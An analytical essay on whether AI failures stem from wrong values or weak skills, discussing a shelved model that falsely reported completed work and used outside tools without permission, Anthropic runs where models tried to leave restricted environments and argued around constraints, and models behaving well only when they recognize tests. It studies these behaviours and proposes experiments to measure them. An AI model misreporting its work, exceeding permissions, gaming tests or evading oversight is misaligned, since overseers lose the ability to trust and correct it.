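In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at doing difficult tasks without help, but had regressed in other ways. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against its unauthorized behaviour.

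The failure to ask permission looks like a value-specification failure. Asking takes little skill, yet the model asked less reliably even as its other abilities improved. Training may have rewarded finished tasks without giving enough weight to the limits users set, much as counting closed tickets encourages the support assistant to close them early. Persistence helps a user who wants a difficult job finished but harms one who wanted the model to stop and ask, so it can count as an improvement on one test and a fault on another.

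The dishonesty is harder to classify. After hundreds of steps, a model might report a test it never ran because it has lost track of what it did. Poor record-keeping would be the better explanation if the model left out tests it had run as often as it reported tests it hadn't. If nearly all its errors made the work look more complete than it was, that would suggest it had learned to win approval with false reports.

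GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so a list of failures in deployed systems would omit it. Including it would create a different bias. If OpenAI had instead found the model disappointing at programming, it would probably have kept training it, and few outsiders would have heard about it. Zeff says major developers rarely drop a release over safety concerns, which helps explain the attention this case received.

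GPT-6 Astra received fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's successor regressed. Although the two comparisons used different tests, they suggest that conduct can get better or worse from one version to the next while skills keep improving.

### Sorting failures by cause

A database of incidents sorted by cause would help only if different people sorted the same cases in the same way. Simple agreement can give a misleading impression of this. Suppose two reviewers each label 80 percent of failures as capability failures and the rest as value failures. By chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent of cases. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

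kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers agree on 80 percent of cases, kappa is only 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38. Their totals could still match, because their disagreements could cancel out. A database could therefore contain a precise-looking ratio of value failures to capability failures even though its reviewers often disagreed about individual cases.

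The Claude incidents suggest that such disagreement would be common. Anthropic changed its classification within weeks, after its researchers read more of the models' reasoning, reran parts of the incidents and examined the models' internal states. It says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give the model's explanations. Reviewers who work from a short news report have far less evidence.

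Anthropic used language models to look for mild biased reasoning during Mythos 5's training, where the model recognized a constraint but argued its way around it. The language models flagged 3.4 percent of training episodes early on and 2.0 percent near the end, and grouped the flagged episodes by the form the reasoning took.

| Form of biased reasoning | Share of flagged episodes |
|---|---|
| Arguing that the tests won't check something | 42.1% |
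| Making up an excuse to give up | 18.6% |
| Guessing what the answer key says | 15.5% |
| Finding a loophole in the rules | 12.7% |
| Explaining away a failure | 10.5% |
| Other forms, including "this isn't real" | less than 1% |

These figures are more useful than a list of incidents because they have a known denominator. But they come from automated judgements about training tasks, and the mild cases may have little to do with the severe one. The justification that mattered most in the Mythos 5 incident, that nothing was real, accounted for only 0.5 percent of the flagged episodes.

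Capability failures can also lead to value failures. Episodes in which a model made excuses for giving up or explained away a failure make up 29 percent of those flagged, and both kinds seem to begin when the model is struggling with its task. Opus 4.7 had likewise spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without success before it turned to a real company. Better skills would remove some of these occasions for misconduct, but harder tasks would create new ones.

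### Faulty requirements in control software

Engineers have long had to ask whether a control system failed because its specification was wrong or because it was built badly. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents for *Out of control*, its guide to the causes of such failures. The 2003 edition retains the analysis from the first edition of 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the incidents.

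| Primary cause | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Faulty specifications caused 15 of these incidents, and faulty design and implementation caused 5. If the two causes were equally common, specifications would account for 15 or more of the 20 by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

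*Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a failure that closely resembles a bad proxy. A factory used its water supply for firefighting and had an alarm that sounded when the pressure fell, so that staff could switch to another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the pipe stayed high and the alarm did not sound. The alarm worked as a detector of low pressure, but its designers had wanted it to detect a loss of water.

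The HSE figures seem to support the view that wrong objectives cause more failures than poor execution, but they cover only errors that remained in the system until an incident. Engineers usually test a program against its specification, which exposes mistakes in the program more readily than mistakes in the specification. Suppose they make 100 specification errors and catch half of them, and make 300 programming errors and catch 95 percent. That leaves 50 specification errors and 15 programming errors, so specification looks like the main problem even though programming errors were originally three times as common.

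Users' approval could not expose a fault in GPT-4o that approval had helped to create, just as a pressure test can't reveal that pressure was the wrong thing to measure. In both cases, somebody has to compare the system with what people wanted, not only with what they measured.

HSE's categories match poorly with the distinction between value and capability failures. IPESearch describes the specification category as including the choice of incorrect equipment for a job and a system's reliability requirements. A valve too weak for its pipe would then count as a specification error, although it fails because it can't do what its designers want. Conversely, goal misgeneralization is a value failure, but it would probably count as faulty implementation. The GPT-4o update could even count as a change made after the system entered service.

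Control software also has no close equivalent to a language model's general skills. Engineers normally give a pressure controller only tasks they know how to program, but people routinely give language models tasks nobody is sure they can do, which creates many more opportunities for capability failures. The HSE ratio is therefore a reason to check AI objectives carefully, but not an estimate of how often they fail.

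### Frequency and severity

Public evidence shows that value failures occur in leading companies' products and in models close to release, but not that they outnumber capability failures. For serious cases, the few available rates suggest that value failures are less common. Anthropic found only seven runs with serious value failures in its wider scan, whereas capability failures remain common in difficult work, as in Bai and colleagues' game-building tests.

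Mild value failures are much harder to compare. Nobody knows how many answers are slightly too agreeable, and users may rate such answers highly. The 2 to 3 percent of training episodes with mildly biased reasoning can't be compared directly with task failures either, because an episode can contain both and developers deliberately choose tasks that models sometimes fail.

Value failures do not necessarily become more frequent as models become more capable. In Anthropic's simulated tests of whether models would try to leave a restricted environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the three, in none. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking learned in flawed training tasks explains much of the difference, and attributes part of the improvement to removing such tasks.

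These cases are better evidence about severity than about likelihood. Mythos 5 worked for hours towards a goal its developers did not want, and a less skilled model would probably have got stuck before it could affect anyone. This supports Shah and colleagues' argument that a competent system with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. But these cases became public because they were serious, so they can't show how harmful a typical value failure is. The GPT-4o update did harm across a great many conversations, while the Claude incidents involved a few runs with powerful tools. The harm also depended on the protections around the models. Anthropic had switched off its usual security filters for the tests, and found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

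## Experiments that could settle the question

Most comparisons of trained values with trained skills, including Guo and colleagues' experiments, are unfair in several ways. The model usually learned the value later than the skill and from less data, the value is narrower, and the two scores use different scales. Any of these differences could explain why the value degrades more.

Ordinary skills also fade when a model learns them in one short stage and is then trained on something else. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in turn. Its score on the first, recognizing what a customer wants, fell from 99.5 to 25.9 by the end. With the order reversed, the model scored 98.9 on that task, and its score fell on the task that now came first. *ACLArena* (2026) reports a similar loss in an agent trained in stages, whose mathematics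 score fell from 23.33 to 6.04 after a stage on online shopping.

### A matched experiment

A fair test would compare a value with a skill and with a morally neutral habit, all learned under the same conditions. If the habit disappears as quickly as the value, the moral content is probably not what makes the value fragile.

Suppose the internet provider wants to run this test on its support assistant. The value is telling customers about a cheaper tariff that would suit them, even though the company would earn less. The skill is working out faults from an invented system of error codes. The habit is ending each support answer with the ticket number in brackets. The experiment has six steps:

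1. Check that the pretrained model does none of the three.
2. Train it on 5,000 examples of each, equally long and varied, in a single stage.
3. Copy the trained model and change the copies in different ways. Fine-tune some on unrelated text, delete weights from others, and add random noise to the weights of the rest.
4. At regular intervals, measure how much of each behaviour is left.
5. Record how much change it takes to remove half of each.
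6. Repeat the experiment with the three behaviours in separate stages, using all six possible orders.

The fourth step can measure each loss as a share of the possible loss, as in the earlier comparison of refusals with exam scores. Here the floor is the score of a copy that never trained on that behaviour. The behaviours should also start at similar scores, but equal data may not produce them. If the model needs 2,000 examples to learn the habit and 8,000 to learn the codes, the researchers should run one version with equal data and another with equal starting scores.

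The later fine-tuning must not favour any of the three. Summaries of weather reports would work because they involve no tariffs, error codes or ticket numbers. The training method must also be the same, because Chen and colleagues found that imitating another model's answers erased far more than reinforcement learning did. Finally, the change must be small enough to leave the rest of the model working. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried 48 combinations of fine-tuning settings and found that helpfulness collapsed once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's output and the original's reached about 0.3 per token.

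The table gives some possible results. Its figures are invented, and show how many fine-tuning steps it takes to remove half of each behaviour. In the first row, the model learned the skill in pretraining, as usually happens. In the other rows, it learned all three behaviours together from equal amounts of data.

| Training | Value | Habit | Skill | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill learned in pretraining | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | Late and thin training |
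| All three matched | 200 | 200 | 200 | Late and thin training, now with stronger evidence |
| All three matched | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | Something that values share with habits |
| All three matched | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Values are special |

In the first row, the habit does no better than the value, which makes late and thin training the likely cause. This isn't proof, because values and habits might both be fragile for another reason. Both are choices between things the model can already do, and a small change may be enough to reverse a choice. The matched runs can distinguish between these explanations.

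Researchers could also reverse the order of training. If the value halves after 200 steps of training on the skill, and the skill halves after 200 steps of training on the value, then whichever is trained first is at risk from later training. The researchers would also need to test several values, skills and habits, because a single value might be unusual.

### The closest existing study

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, came closest to this design. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2 7B on one skill task and one safety task, in both orders, with 2,261 examples of each. The skill tasks were school science and two sets of common-sense questions. The safety tasks were judging whether statements were toxic, answering questions designed to reveal social bias, and responding gracefully to criticism of an offensive remark. In all nine pairs, training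 on the second task lowered the score on the first task more when the first was the safety task. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 points for skill tasks.

This is the best direct evidence that values are more fragile, but part of the gap comes from how the scores are scaled. Guessing would score about 50 percent on the yes-or-no common-sense questions, and the model scored only 61 percent before the second stage. Training on the bias questions then removed 7.4 points, or two thirds of the score above guessing. In the opposite order, the bias score fell 13.5 points from 98, but because those questions have three options, that is only about a fifth of the score above guessing. Measured this way, the common-sense skill lost more than the safety task in that pair, though the safety task still lost more in the other eight pairs.

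The match was also incomplete. Llama-2 had probably learned a good deal of science and common sense in pretraining, so its skills did not come only from the 2,261 examples. The experiment also didn't include a neutral habit for comparison, and judging whether a statement is toxic tests knowledge at least as much as values.

To look for a cause, Ung and colleagues also measured sharpness, which is how steeply a model's error on a task can rise when its weights move away from where training left them. As in Springer and colleagues' theory, the possible damage grows with the square of the distance, so a behaviour four times as sharp as another can suffer the same rise in error when the weights move half as far. Two of the three safety tasks were markedly sharper than the skill tasks, and sharpness accounted for 85 percent of the variation in forgetting. Testing a neutral habit, such as adding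 ticket numbers, would show whether this has anything to do with values. If that habit were as sharp and as easily lost as the safety tasks, sharpness would be a better explanation than moral content.

### Skills that last while refusals fade

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. On average, compliance with harmful requests rose from 52.1 to 68.7 percent in Mistral-7B and from 5.8 to 33.5 percent in Llama-3-8B. Scores on the newly learned tasks fell by at most 2.3 points on average, although each task had only 5,000 examples. Training that comes late and uses few examples therefore doesn't always fade quickly. But the new tasks all trained the models to do what the user asked, so they may have weakened refusals without interfering with one another.

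The order made a large difference. Science questions brought Llama's harmful compliance to only 10.4 percent when they came first, but to an average of 47.7 percent when they came last. An experiment that tested only one order could have found either a small effect or a large one.

Llama also became much less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its refusal rate on these fell from 72.4 to 12.3 percent, a bigger drop than for harmful requests. The two drops were measured on different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model became less ready to refuse in general rather than less able to recognize harm. Conversely, when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 examples of safe behaviour into each stage and trained Mistral to copy them, harmful compliance fell to 1.0 percent but refusals of the harmless requests rose from 13.0 to 66.4 percent. A matched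 experiment should therefore score a value both on cases where it applies and on similar cases where it doesn't.

### Putting safety data into pretraining

If the problem is that values are trained late and on little data, a value learned early from plenty of data should last longer. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on different texts, gave them all ordinary safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics.

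| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus warning tags on harmful text | 8.4% |

Before the mathematics, all the models had low rates, so a test at that point would have missed the difference. The result in the last row also depended on a search program that, at each step of the model's writing, dropped the continuations that seemed most likely to lead to a warning tag.

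In a more direct comparison of timing, a model that learned the tags in pretraining complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 30 percent for a model that learned them only in fine-tuning. But the first model had also seen far more tagged text, and probably the other safety data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of earlier training from that of more training.

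Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, introduced safety data at the beginning of pretraining, after 20 percent, after 60 percent, or never. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20 percent gave the safest models after fine-tuning on mathematics, while starting at the beginning worked best with the search program that avoids warning tags. An earlier start also meant more safety data, but more data did not consistently make the models safer, so timing seems to matter in its own right. Researchers could isolate the effect of timing by keeping the amount of safety data fixed and moving it to different points in pretraining.

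The kind of fine-tuning also affects the answer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares two groups of models that learned to reflect on the safety of their responses. One group learned this in both pretraining and later training, and the other only in later training. Harmless fine-tuning did little damage to the behaviour in either group, but fine-tuning designed to remove safety quickly erased it in the group that had learned it only in later training.

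Tice and colleagues trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs, and the effects lasted even when the stories came late in training. After safety training, the models chose misaligned actions 13.2 percent of the time if the stories had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2 percent if they had appeared only in a short extra stage at the end. Fine-tuning models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code hardly changed these rates. This makes it unlikely that every trained value is fragile.

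None of these teams changed a skill or a habit along with the value. Their results show that some values can last through later training, but not whether they last as long as a skill learned at the same time from the same amount of data.

### Separate damage, distance and size

Researchers could also look for changes that damage only values and others that damage only skills. Suppose they find that removing 1 percent of the weights halves performance on the tariff advice but leaves the error codes intact. The advice might depend on separate parts of the network, or it might be more easily damaged. If removing a different 1 percent halves performance on the error codes but leaves the advice intact, a difference in how easily they are damaged can't explain both results. The researchers would have to search equally hard for both sets of weights and test the damage on new conversations. They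 should also check the ticket numbers, because weights that support every recently learned behaviour are not specific to values.

Researchers could compare how far values and skills carry over by testing both at increasing distances from the training data. Testing them in the same conversations would keep the distance equal. The support assistant might train on chats with households, then handle chats with small businesses, telephone transcripts, and finally whole repairs without supervision. Suppose that, across these four settings, the value retains 90, 80, 50 and 30 percent of its training gains and the skill retains 90, 85, 75 and 70 percent. These invented figures would support the claim that values carry over less far. OpenAI's midtraining study found that the effect of its documents faded on distant tests, but it had no newly taught skill for comparison.

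The whole experiment also needs repeating across model sizes, because current evidence conflicts. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that larger models lost less of their safety training, but Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that larger models tended more strongly to return to their pretrained behaviour. The useful measure is the amount of change that halves the skill divided by the amount that halves the value. If this ratio fell from 10 in a model with 1 billion parameters to 4 in one with 8 billion and 1.5 in one with 70 billion, the greater fragility of values might be mainly a problem of small models.

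| Hypothesis | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Values are inherently fragile | The value halves first in every order, even with matched training | The habit halves just as early |
| Values suffer from late and thin training | Matched behaviours halve together, and earlier or more plentiful data protects all three | The value still halves first when training is matched |
| Choices are easier to reverse than skills | The value and the habit halve early, and the skill lasts | The habit lasts as long as the skill |
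| Later training pushes against the value | The value halves first only when the new data rewards conflicting behaviour | The value also halves first under noise or neutral training |
| Values carry over less far | The gap between value and skill widens with distance from training | Both decline at the same rate |
| Values and skills rely on separate parts of the network | Some changes damage only values and others damage only skills | Every change that damages one also damages the other |

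More than one hypothesis may be true. Values could be easy to reverse and also suffer from thin training.

### Rare failures and tests that a model recognizes

Measuring when half of a behaviour disappears reveals little about rare failures. A tenfold rise in a model's rate of serious deception, from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 1,000, lowers its honesty score only from 99.99 to 99.9 percent.

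Showing that a failure is rare takes a great many trials. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a company whose assistant handles a million tickets a month would face 1,000 failures a month. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 conversations are rewordings of 30 situations, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials would, and the upper limit is then closer to 10 percent.

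The formula applies equally to skills, but a model that recognizes tests creates a problem mainly for values. A model that can't solve an equation won't solve it because someone is watching. A model that would deceive a customer may be honest whenever it thinks it is in a test. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognizes:

observed failure rate = real failure rate × share of tests it does not recognize

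Suppose a model deceives 1 in 100 real customers but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, they will show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If it completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognizes 90 percent of them, only the other 300 are informative, and they put an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on the real rate. If it recognizes every test, no number of trials will help. Skill scores can also mislead if a model deliberately underperforms, but underperforming makes it look less able than it is, whereas behaving well only in tests makes its values look safer than they are.

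Researchers can reduce the problem of models recognizing tests by building tests from records of real use, or by adding and removing signs of a test to see whether the model's behavior changes. They can't assume that a model's guesses about its surroundings are right, since Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. Small models probably recognize tests less often, so the matched experiment is easier to interpret with them. If a value seems to become more durable as models get larger, part of the reason may be that larger models recognize tests better.

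Recognition can also affect training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model could acquire an unintended goal early in post-training and then pretend to be aligned to keep it. They think good values from pretraining might make this less likely, but they have not tested the idea.

### Theorems that would count as evidence

A theorem could support the claim that values are inherently fragile if it showed that models lose values faster than matched skills and habits because of a property that only the values have. Someone would then have to measure that property in real models. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't support the claim, because it concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, not how long a trained behaviour lasts.

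Ji and colleagues prove a result about durability. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, because good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. In their idealized setting, a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small safety dataset, and then a little new data arrives. Its compression of both older datasets gets worse, at rates that depend on their sizes. Apart from a constant factor:

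rate of loss on safety data ÷ rate of loss on pretraining data = size of pretraining data ÷ size of safety data

With 1 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 billion tokens of safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. The proof doesn't depend on the small dataset being about safety, so the fit to a billion tokens of support answers that end in ticket numbers would worsen just as fast. The theorem therefore supports thin training as the explanation, as far as its assumptions hold. Its assumptions include that the datasets have separate, independent distributions of a particular mathematical form. Tice and colleagues looked for the predicted return to pretrained behaviour when they fine-tuned on 728 million tokens of harmless data, and did not find it.

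A theorem about feedback would be more relevant to whether values are special. It might show that when an agent keeps learning from the results of its actions, errors in its skills shrink while equally large errors in its goals remain. Researchers could test this by giving agents matched errors of both kinds and letting them work without human correction. But if a theorem using only sharpness and the amount of data correctly predicted how long values, skills and habits last, that would be strong evidence that values need no special explanation.
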